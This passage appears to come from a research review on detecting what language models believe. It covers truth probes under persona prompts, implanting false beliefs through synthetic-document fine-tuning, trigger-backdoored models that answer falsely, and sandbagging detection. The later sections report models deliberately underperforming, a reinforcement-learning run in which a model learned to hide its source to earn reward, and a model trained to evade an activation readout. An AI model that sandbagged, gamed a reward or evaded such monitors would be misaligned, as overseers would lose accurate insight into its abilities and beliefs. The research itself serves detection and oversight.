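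They ruled out one simple version of this explanation by fitting a second probe to separate the falsehoods a persona would accept from those it would reject. This probe was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the truth probe doesn't just detect what the persona would endorse. But a persona prompt could still move claims the persona accepts along the truth direction because they suit the context.

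The control experiments give this explanation some support. In Llama, 32 facts about the right person's life produced a difference of 0.88. The same number of facts about other personas produced 0.67, about three quarters as much, and encyclopedia-style facts on unrelated subjects produced about 0.35. In Qwen, however, only facts about the right person favored the persona's falsehoods.

The scores are weakly related to behavior. Lightly fine-tuned models stood by about 7% of the claims whose scores were one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This relationship comes from layer 30, which is less reliable.

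### Testing the model's own answers

Von Klinski and colleagues criticize this study because its statements appeared in the user's turn. The probe therefore measured how the model, while in character, processes a claim that someone else makes. It remains unclear whether the model would have made the claim itself.

Their own dataset consists of answers that the models wrote. They chose 15 personas whose views contradict established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The system prompts described the character without saying how to answer any question. One was "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist." Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered yes-or-no questions twice, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only the 1,486 questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant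 and incorrectly as the persona, which left 8,916 responses.

The experiment tested whether lie detectors would classify the persona's falsehoods as lies or as the character's sincere views. At first, most of the eight earlier probes did well on Llama, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used.

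To prevent this, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In one pair, a conspiracy theorist either calls the Moon landing a film-set hoax or says the evidence confirms it was real. A probe that tracks the assistant's knowledge should score the second answer higher, even though the character would give the first. The score of one probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

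Most of the probes did better when the researchers placed both answers after the assistant prompt than when both followed the persona prompt, even though the false answers were then the ones that didn't belong. Unfamiliar text was therefore not the only explanation.

### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under a persona prompt, the false answer is also more likely, matches the character's belief and follows the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each of these confounds, in which the true answer always has the opposite property.

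The likelihood test shows the model a game that awards points for wrong answers. After the player answers wrongly for many rounds, the model predicts another wrong answer.

In the persona-belief test, a character called Nora privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her, so the true answer, 42, contradicts Nora without breaking an instruction.

In the compliance test, only the false answer follows the required format. The model must give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the true answer is written as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]".

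The table gives the AUROCs for Llama. One earlier probe appears in two versions.

| What the probe was fitted on | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions, classifier | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
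| Honest or untruthful instructions, main direction of difference | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Stories with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
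| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Eight of the nine earlier versions scored below chance on the compliance test. The exception was the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", whose scores were reversed in several other tests. Many of these probes evidently respond to whether a reply is the right one to give in the situation, which also better explains Gemma's scores on opposite day.

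But compliance doesn't fully explain the failures under persona prompts. The probe fitted on true and false replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score but still reached 0.90 with the shared persona prompt. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored only 0.17 with the shared persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't found all the confounds.

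### A probe that separates facts from instructions

The new probe is trained on simple true and false statements, along with questions that come with an instruction to answer wrongly. For example, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data includes both answers, with "Yes" labeled as true and "No" as false. The probe therefore has to distinguish the true answer from the instructed one, as Jayabahu's mixed probe did.

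It was the only probe that scored at least 0.90 in all three models, with separate prompts and with the shared persona prompt. The perfect scores on two of the confound tests are weaker evidence than the persona results, because the added questions set truth against both likelihood and compliance, while the training data contains no personas. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores aren't surprising.

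Fictional characters were the hardest. In Gemma 3, the new probe scored only 0.69 for the wizard under the shared prompt. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about the real one. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only single questions, so it is unclear how the probe would do in long conversations, where a similar probe fitted by Lampinen and colleagues sometimes reversed.

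### Whether the two studies agree

Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly when they placed the statements in the model's own turn. If so, the small probe shifts weren't caused by the model reading the claims as a user's words. However, the appendix they cite covers how much the probes changed after fine-tuning and gives no scores for statements in the model's turn. Another model also wrote the statements, so placing them in the tested model's turn doesn't show that it would have chosen to make them. The challenges have the same limitation, because they began with claims the researchers had placed in the model's turn.

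The new dataset fills part of this gap. Given only a short prompt, all three models wrote falsehoods that suited their personas, and the new probe could still distinguish these from true answers. This supports the main finding about role-play, that information about the facts remains available while the model speaks in character.

The two studies measure different things, though. An AUROC could stay near 1 even if a persona moved its falsehoods some distance toward "true", so von Klinski and colleagues can't confirm or rule out the smaller shifts in the first study. They also read the activations after the answer was complete, so their results don't show that the model used its knowledge of the facts while writing.

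Their results also raise a doubt about the probe used by Sturgeon and colleagues. In Llama, a probe fitted on similar plain statements did only slightly better than chance on the persona answers when read at the last token of the answer (AUROC 0.63), but reached 0.90 when read at the token that ends the turn. Sturgeon and colleagues read their probe at the last token of the statement. They used a much deeper layer, where the probe worked well on ordinary facts in chat format, but they didn't check how well it separated true from false answers under a persona.

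### Using role-play to build a lie detector

Researchers can use role-play to build a lie detector as well as to test one. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had models play honest and deceptive characters, then used the difference-of-means direction between the two groups to detect lies. The method needs no examples of real lies, and in three of four models it ranked lies in Liars' Bench better than probes trained on a single dataset.

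It was much less useful for lies about what a model knows. Al Zami and colleagues compared characters who falsely denied knowing an answer with characters who honestly didn't know, using only cases in which the model replied "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. The three main directions from role-play separated the lies from the honest replies no better in Llama and Qwen than random directions might.

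The researchers also built a direction without role-play by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, writing the same denial after both. This direction separated lies from honest denials in two models, did so narrowly in a third and failed in the fourth. A direction based on acting dishonestly may therefore capture how dishonest characters talk but not whether the speaker knows the statement is false.

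### Asking for a belief inside and outside the instruction

A simpler approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. But a model told to give a false answer may treat this question as part of the same task. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) therefore asked the same model twice, first with the instruction to answer falsely still in the prompt, then in a fresh conversation containing only the original question and the model's earlier answer. The model chose from ten categories, which the researchers converted to scores from 0.05 (almost certainly incorrect) to 0.95 (almost certainly correct).

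On one set of 100 ethical dilemmas, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B gave their deceptive answers average scores between 0.05 and 0.07 under the instruction. In the fresh conversation, their scores were all about 0.05, the lowest possible. Scores from the third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rose from about 0.1 to between 0.17 and 0.25. On two other question sets, scores also usually rose without the instruction, but they stayed below 0.3. The instruction alone therefore does not explain the models' low belief in these answers.

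Two features of the test make the agreement less surprising. A separate model classified answers as deceptive by checking both the reasoning and the answer for signs that the tested model recognized the falsehood, which selects cases where a low score is likely. In an ethical dilemma, the "incorrect" answer is the choice labeled wrong in the dataset, so a low score may reflect disapproval rather than disbelief.

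Qwen's scores were different for answers that the monitor did not count as deceptive, which include refusals and answers that the model openly presented as wrong. Average scores for these ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 under the instruction and from 0.47 to 0.94 in the fresh conversation. So a model's report about its belief can depend heavily on its role at the time, and a low score given in that role is not reliable evidence of what it would say as the ordinary assistant.

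Asad and colleagues also tested models that earlier researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained a trigger, such as a female name. Without the trigger, the models were right at least 90% of the time. With it, a Gemma model and a Qwen model gave their false answers average belief scores of 0.84 and 0.87. Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believe what they were trained to say. But the trigger was still in the prompt when the models rated their answers, so it may have changed the rating along with the answer. If a model gives the same false answer a low score in a conversation without the trigger, its high score with the trigger was probably part of the trained response.

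## Facts stated in a prompt compared with facts trained into the weights

In most of the experiments so far, a model read a false claim and researchers tried to work out whether the model believed it. A false claim that the model does believe would be a useful comparison. Slocum and colleagues tried to create such beliefs by training false claims into a model's weights, and ran the same tests on a model that had only read the claims in its prompt. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

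The measure of belief depth covers how far the model relies on a claim (generality), how far it stands by the claim (robustness), and whether its activations represent the claim as they do genuine knowledge (representation).

### Three ways to implant a claim

The researchers wrote 24 false claims and sorted them by how strongly the model's existing knowledge opposes them:

| Class | Example | What the model already knows |
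|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Some reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
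| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge that contradicts it |

The cake claim is in the egregious class, although a wrong oven temperature seems easier to believe than some other claims in that class, such as that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. Each claim came with a description of a world in which it is true. The cake description also recommends frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

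They then implanted the claims in Llama-3.3-70B in three ways:

- Prompting: Another model wrote 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Direct weight editing: An algorithm changed selected weights so that the sentence "The optimal temperature for cake baking is" would continue with 450°F instead of 350°F. It handles one short sentence at a time, so the researchers split each description into many such sentences.
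- Synthetic document fine-tuning: A model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat the claim as true. The researchers trained Llama on them, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages that help keep it from bringing up cakes in unrelated conversations.

### Whether the model uses the claim

The tests of generality don't mention the claim. For the cake claim, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate how much bakeries spend maintaining equipment. The last task is relevant because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fit 450°F or 350°F better, and the researchers dropped unclear answers.

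Prompting and document training both worked well here, except on egregious claims. Directly editing the weights mostly failed. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest, and making more edits per claim didn't help.

When the researchers replaced the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the claim much less in related reasoning. Training on paraphrases seems to produce something closer to the trained reflex described earlier, where a model has learned an answer but not what follows from it.

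Even varied documents don't always prevent this. Højmark and Scheurer of Apollo Research report in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026) that their models often recalled a trained fact when asked but didn't use it in later tasks. Writing documents closer to the task helped. For example, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model rewrites some code, while a document about that kind of code might. So a model can fail a test of generality without doubting the claim, because nothing in the task prompted the model to recall it.

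### Whether the model defends the claim

Prompted and trained claims differ much more when the model is challenged on them. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, another model argued against the claim for four turns.

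In these tests, models often stopped asserting prompted claims but kept asserting most trained ones. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, which they actually rejected. After the warning about fine-tuning, the prompted model answered that the amendment had been defeated, while the trained model answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%.

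The comparison isn't entirely even, because a prompted model that is told something is false can look for the false statement in the prompt, while a trained model has no such text to check. The prompted model's answer still shows that it had kept the true result and could distinguish it from what the prompt said, much as GPT-5.5 and Claude did when told to use their own knowledge.

More reasoning didn't undo the trained claims either. Slocum and colleagues trained six claims into Qwen3-32B, one at a time, and had it think for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. In one case, it noted that baking at 350°F is common advice but still decided on 450°F. It changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning. The old fact was evidently still available to the model, so document training can make a model prefer a new claim without erasing the old fact.

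Training worked less well for egregious claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was more likely to be real, neither prompting nor document training worked well for egregious claims. Across all 24 claims, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well training worked on most tests.

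The model's support for a trained claim also fell substantially in an experiment where it appeared to search the web and find a detailed description of the true facts. When the search returned the false description instead, the original model shifted about as far toward the false claim. A convincing document therefore weakens a model's support for a trained claim in much the same way as it weakens support for genuine knowledge. This experiment is a better comparison than the debate because it includes facts that the model learned in the ordinary way.

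### Training on text that the model knows is false

Training on the documents could also teach a model that people want it to act as if cakes bake at 450°F. To test for this, the researchers told the original model to pretend that the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinize its answers. In situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model gave up subtle claims, and claims about events before the training data ended, much more often than the trained model did.

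They next warned in every training document that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version of the warning identified the false parts. The model could recognize the warnings when asked about them, but training on these documents still implanted most claims. Only belief in egregious claims weakened.

Training the model to pretend had a very different effect. The researchers trained it on conversations in which the system prompt called the claims false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed that prompt after training, the model did not believe the claims. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A warning that the text was false therefore mattered less than whether the model learned the text as part of a role.

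*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) cautions that document training doesn't provide a known belief to compare other cases with. Checking whether the training worked is the same problem as finding out what any model believes, and the model could still be playing a role. The pretense experiments make role-playing less likely for the more plausible claims, but they can't rule out a role the model keeps up in every test.

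### Standard and adversarial probes

The third part of belief depth is representation. The researchers first used a standard truth probe, fitted on ordinary facts unrelated to the implanted claims. They gave the model multiple-choice questions and read its activations at the end of each answer. A claim counted as believed only if the probe scored the false answer (450°F for cakes) as true and the correct answer (350°F) as false.

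Most claims passed this test after either prompting or document training, except the most egregious ones. By this measure, a model that has only read the 450°F claim in its prompt looks much like one trained on it. However, the probe was less reliable on ordinary chat answers, where it often favored the false claims even in the original model.

They then tried a stricter test, adversarial probing, to see whether any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They trained 20 false claims and 20 true ones into Llama-3.1-8B and included 20 more topics on which they had not trained it. They fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. Unlike the standard probe, this one is trained on other implanted falsehoods, so it can learn whatever they have in common.

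The adversarial probes detected most implanted falsehoods. They failed on all the trained claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and on three of the five about earlier events. The failures on later events are unsurprising, since the original data contained nothing that contradicted those claims.

A model could still believe a claim that such a probe detects, because the probe may be relying on a confound, such as a trace that training left in the activations. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" much more often than ordinary web pages did, and the adversarial probe responded partly to features for what is normal or expected. It also responded to features for hypothetical scenarios. These are harder to dismiss as a confound, because a model that represents a claim as hypothetical may not fully accept it.

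The true claims are a partial control, because the researchers implanted them with the same kind of documents. A probe that only detected synthetic text would misclassify them. When the researchers left out the true claims, the probe could also use signs of synthetic training, and it detected more of the false claims about earlier events. But the control may not remove the clue about surprise, since a model writing about a true claim would probably call it surprising less often.

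Other traces of training have even less to do with truth. Slocum and colleagues found words related to an implanted claim by comparing a small model's activations before and after training, even on unrelated web pages. When they asked trained models what information they had recently learned, the models mentioned the claim about equally often whether the question described the information as true or false, so the mentions didn't show that the models regarded the claim as false. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which also used the cake claim, reduced such traces by training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text, but these changes also affected how far the model's answers agreed with the claim.

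### Training one model to accept any tagged claim

Document training needs a separate run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat any claim inside a special tag as its own knowledge. If this works, a model can come to believe a claim just by reading it, which the original prompted models didn't do.

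They had a model write about 10,000 false claims on subjects from astronomy to cooking, along with documents that treat each one as true. In training, a claim appears in the tag in the system prompt, followed by a matching document. For example, the claim might be that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared, and the document might be a nostalgic essay about it. The model learns to predict only the document. The training data also includes true claims in the tag, so that the model doesn't learn to associate the tag with falsehood, and ordinary conversations in which the tag is missing, empty or irrelevant.

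The researchers put a new claim in the tag and asked the model questions. They measured the belief rate, which is the share of responses that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. When the original Qwen3-8B acted on a claim, its response nearly always mentioned the source. After training, given the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, the model could calculate the company's age from that date and write "I remember" in its reasoning, as if it had learned the claim before reading the prompt.

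On simple questions, the belief rate for new claims rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. The rate was lower for false claims from two public datasets, rising from about 0.16 after training on 100 claims to about 0.6 after 4,000.

The trained model also used tagged claims in indirect reasoning. It did nearly as well as models trained on a single claim each when answering questions about consequences and making rough estimates. It did worse on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt more often, and on claims about recent events. Sutradhar and Roger suggest that it attributed those events to the prompt because it had no earlier knowledge of them.

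Tagged claims were weaker under pressure than separately trained ones. In one test, the user twice told the model that reliable sources contradicted a claim. Across 80 claims, the original model with ordinary prompting still held the claim after both objections in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model.

The belief rate depends heavily on whether the model mentions its source, and this didn't improve in the largest model tested. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of tagged claims after training on 1,000 or more, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so most of its apparent belief was just following the tag. One model can't establish a trend, but it may be harder to make a more capable model lose track of where a claim came from.

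Even the smaller model accepts a claim only when it is in the tag, which is the behavior Sutradhar and Roger chose their training settings to produce. Similarly, the claims from the pretense training disappeared when the prompt was removed. The model may have learned to believe tagged claims for the length of a conversation, or to speak as someone who believes them.

### Reading doubt with the Jacobian lens

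Because behavior can't settle this, Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of doubt inside the model. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens turns activations from the middle of the network into a ranked list of words the model is inclined to output, now or later.

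It does this by estimating how a small change in an activation vector affects the final layer. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. The lens averages these tables over many texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final layer's vector at the same token or a later one. The "norm" step rescales the final vector, the model's own matrix $W_U$ turns it into a score for every word or word piece in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

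The lens can detect words that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then "seven". When they began the model's reply with a factual error, such as a wrong capital city, words like "false" and "despite" appeared. When they asked the model to think of a sport, it chose soccer. Replacing the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it say rugby, so the model uses some of the information the lens detects.

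Sutradhar and Roger turned this into a score for doubt. They took the ten highest-ranked words at each token and layer and counted how many were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". Qwen often represents these ideas in Chinese. These are the average counts in the middle layers just after the model has read the tag:

| Model | False claim in the tag | True claim in the tag |
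|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained to accept tagged claims | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Trained on one false claim, reading that claim | 0.006 | not reported |
| Trained on one false claim, reading other false claims | 0.324 | not reported |

The original model thus represents a tagged falsehood as false, with about one word indicating falsehood for every two lists. The trained model's lists contain almost no such words, as if the claim were true. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same results, so the difference didn't arise because the lens had stopped working after training.

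There is reason for caution, though, because training also reduced the count for false statements in the system prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The model may have become less inclined to question its system prompt in general, and a model that doesn't check a claim will show no doubt about it, whether or not it believes the claim.

The word list could also miss pretense. When Claude played a character, the lens tended to show "fictional" and "disclaimer", which are not on the English list, instead of words for error. If the trained model treats a tagged claim as part of a role, the count could be near zero even though other words indicate the role. The experiment could easily be extended to check for those words.

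The study that introduced the lens examined large Claude models and leaves open how well its account applies to small ones. According to the study, some well-practiced computations also leave no trace in the lens, so a low count can't prove that the model has no doubts.

### Why the probe and the lens disagree about prompted claims

The two methods seem to give opposite results for claims that a model has only read in a prompt. The standard probe scored most of these claims as true, while the lens showed that the original Qwen model registered them as false.

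The probe results come from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the lens results from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Llama's prompt was the most persuasive of 20 system prompts, while Qwen's was a bare claim in a tag. The probe was applied at the end of a multiple-choice answer, and the lens at the end of the claim and on the words of a reply. Any of these differences could affect the results, and the persuasiveness of the prompt probably does.

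But the two methods also measure different things, so both results could be right even for the same model and prompt. If the prompt says that cakes bake at 450°F, then 450°F is the right answer in that conversation. Truth probes often respond to this, as we have seen, while the lens detects words of doubt. A model could prepare to answer "450°F" and still be inclined to call the claim mistaken if asked about it.

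That interpretation fits both how prompted models behave under pressure and another result from Slocum and colleagues. When the system prompt warned the model that it had been trained on something false, the standard probe's scores fell more for prompted claims than for trained ones. If the probe had been detecting a settled belief, a change in instructions shouldn't have lowered its scores so much. The lens therefore seems the better method for prompted claims, although running both methods on the same model and prompts would be a much fairer test.

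### Training against a measure of belief

The trained Qwen model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. Sutradhar and Roger tried to stop this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded a response only if it acted on the tagged claim and never mentioned the tag or prompt, even in its reasoning.

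This is almost exactly how the belief rate is defined. A model can earn the reward either by coming to treat the claim as its own knowledge or by still following the tag but no longer saying so. Both raise the belief rate equally. Before this training, a mention of the tag was useful evidence that the model was only going along with the claim. Afterward, the lack of a mention may just mean that the model has learned to leave it out.

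Some of their early attempts went wrong. In one run, the model learned to write almost no reasoning and reached a perfect belief rate. In another, the reward gave some credit for referring to the prompt indirectly. The model acted on 95% of the claims, but when asked direct questions, it cited the prompt in 78% to 93% of those cases.

In the final version, the belief rate on claims from public datasets, a measure that resembled the reward, rose from about 0.55 to at least 0.74 for Qwen3-8B and a small Llama model. Qwen improved less on a measure that didn't resemble the reward: the share of conversations in which it maintained a claim after two objections rose from 47% to 55%. The two tests used different claims, but we would expect this gap if the model had partly learned to hide its source.

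The lens wasn't part of the reward, which makes it more trustworthy here, but it isn't fully independent, because it measures what a model is inclined to say and the reward changes what the model says. It also can't show much about what reinforcement learning added, because the count of falsity words was already near zero beforehand. Before reinforcement learning, the count was unrelated to which claims the model would defend against objections. Afterward, the model defended claims with higher counts less often (a rank correlation of −0.37), so the lens may still detect some doubt that the model no longer expresses.

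## Telling sandbagging from ignorance and from pretense

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and decide on safeguards partly from the scores. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 four-option chemistry questions correctly, when guessing would give about 25. There are three possible causes of its wrong answers:

- Ignorance: the model hasn't learned the answer and can't work it out.
- Sandbagging: the model could give the right answer, but gives a wrong one so that its ability stays hidden.
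- Pretense: the model could give the right answer, but is speaking as a character who couldn't.

These are the results we would expect in clear cases:

| | Ignorance | Sandbagging | Pretense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Near chance, and worst on hard questions | Anything up to the model's real ability, and below chance if it avoids right answers | Whatever suits the character |
| After removing the instruction or role | No change | Recovers, unless training put the behavior in the weights | Recovers, unless training put the role in the weights |
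| Internal readout | No option stands out as right | The right option stands out | The right option stands out |
| After brief training on correct answers | Little gain | Large gain | Large gain |

The table lists several ways to rule out ignorance but hardly any way to tell sandbagging from pretense. The prediction about a model's internals during pretense comes from the persona experiments, in which a probe could still separate true answers from the falsehoods a model wrote in character. Sandbagging and pretense can also overlap, since a model might play an ignorant character to hide what it knows.

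Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a model pretending to be ignorant can score much like one that is. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, gave GPT-5.6 250 four-option reasoning questions. It got 96.8% right normally and 97.6% when told to imitate a weak model. When told to answer as a beginner student, it got 32%, and its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters.

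The pattern of a model's errors can be better evidence of sandbagging than the total. Gan and colleagues compared a small model that they had trained to score lower with a model that really was weaker, both with an overall accuracy of about 75%. The weaker model got 83% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones right. The model trained to score lower got 78% and 41%, so it missed too few hard questions for a model of that apparent ability. People who sorted the two models' errors into types, such as calculation mistakes and misreadings, found practically the same mix in both, so an evaluator who read the answers one at a time could miss the difference. Comparing accuracy by difficulty requires a suitable weaker model, which may not exist for a new kind of test.

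### Scoring worse than a guesser

Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. In one kind of test, the patient sees something and later has to pick it out from two options. A patient who remembers nothing should be right about half the time. One who is right much less often than that must have recognized many of the correct options and avoided them.

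The same reasoning applies to a model. If it guesses on 100 questions with four options each, its chance of getting 12 or fewer right is

$$P(X \le 12) = \sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{100}{k} \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{3}{4}\right)^{100-k} \approx 0.001$$

Each term is the chance of getting exactly $k$ questions right. A guesser would score this low about once in a thousand tests, so guessing is a poor explanation for such a score. But one in a thousand isn't the probability that the model was guessing. An evaluator who runs thousands of tests should expect a few such scores from guessers.

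The calculation also assumes that the model's answers are unrelated to the right ones. Gan and colleagues show that favoring one letter doesn't break this assumption. If the right answer is option $c$ in a share $p_c$ of the questions, and the model picks that option in a share $q_c$ of its answers regardless of content, its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_c p_c\, q_c \ge \min_c p_c$$

In their test, D was the right answer least often, at 23.7%, so even a model that always answered D would get about 23.7% right. But a model could score well below chance without sandbagging if the wrong options are common misconceptions that it learned in training.

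A score above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging either. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that even people who fake memory loss rarely score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests.

### Models that favor a letter

In April 2026, Cacioli tried the method on three small models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The questions covered physics, law, psychology and economics, and each had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. Cacioli prompted the models to "deliberately underperform" and to answer like a much weaker model, which mixes sandbagging with pretense.

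None of the twelve combinations of model and subject gave a score significantly below chance. The lowest was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B on law. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction to do badly. Llama followed it, but largely by favoring certain letters. It answered E 32% of the time and F 26%, regardless of which answer was right. In physics, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points on questions whose right answer was E. A below-chance test can't detect this strategy, because a model that picks letters without regard to the content scores at about chance.

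Two of the models could avoid right answers when given the more specific instruction to pick the least likely answer. Qwen got only 2.4% right in economics and Phi got 3%, but Llama never fell below 10%, even with this instruction. These small models were also poor at pretending to be ignorant. They usually scored about as well as normal when told to answer as a struggling student.

Cacioli tested whether the order of the options explained Llama's preference by rotating them in a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Llama still answered E about half the time. It was right on 72% of the questions whose right answer had moved to E, and on 4% of those whose right answer had moved to A. Someone who saw only the questions with the answer at A might think Llama was avoiding the right answer. Llama gave the same letter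 before and after the rotation on only 37% of questions, below the 50% Cacioli had required in advance to confirm that it was following position, so the content still had some influence.

Larger models can behave differently. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer at a stated fraction of their ability. Both scored above 90% when asked for 80% or 60%. When asked for 40%, Claude fell to 22.4% and Gemini to 12.8%. At the lowest level tested for each, both answered only 3 of 250 questions correctly (1.2%), while guessing would get about 60 right. The below-chance test easily detects scores this low, but it worked here because the models dropped further than they were asked to. It would miss a model that kept its score at 30%.

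### Reading the answer a model recognizes

Another forensic method, the Concealed Information Test, looks for recognition instead of errors. An investigator shows a suspect a true detail of a crime, such as the weapon, among plausible alternatives. A stronger bodily response to the true detail suggests that the suspect recognizes it.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this to activations. For each question $q$ that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything, take the activation vector at the end of each option. The direction $w$ is the average difference between the right option and the wrong ones:

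$$w = \operatorname*{mean}_{q}\Big(x_{q,\text{right}} - \operatorname*{mean}_{j \ne \text{right}} x_{q,j}\Big), \qquad r_j = x_j \cdot w$$

On a new question, the option with the highest score $r_j$ counts as the one the model recognizes. Dingeto fitted $w$ on honest answers, where the right option is also the one the model is about to choose, so the readout could have followed the chosen answer, as Jayabahu's ally-fitted probe did. It mostly followed the right answer instead:

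| Condition | Right option scored highest |
|---|---|
| Eight models, told to answer wrongly | 70% to 87% |
| The same models, on questions they can't answer | 28% to 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B, trained to make more natural-looking mistakes | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B, after training that removes hazardous knowledge | 39% |

The last figure is close to the 35% for questions that this model couldn't answer in the first place. The readout therefore separates hidden answers from missing ones fairly well, but it can't distinguish knowledge that training removed from knowledge the model never had. The separation is also less clear for the model that made more natural mistakes, because its lower figure is closer to what ignorance would produce.

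An auditor may not know the right answers, so Dingeto also built a detector that works without them. It still needs the model's activations and a version of the model from before the training that may have taught it to hide answers. Dingeto fitted the direction on that earlier version. The detector measures how much higher the top-scoring option scores than the option the model chose. For a model trained to answer wrongly without a trigger, the detector distinguished hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of only 0.72. For two models that other researchers had trained, the AUROCs were 0.89 and 0.85. Dingeto also found that a model trained specifically to evade the readout could defeat it.

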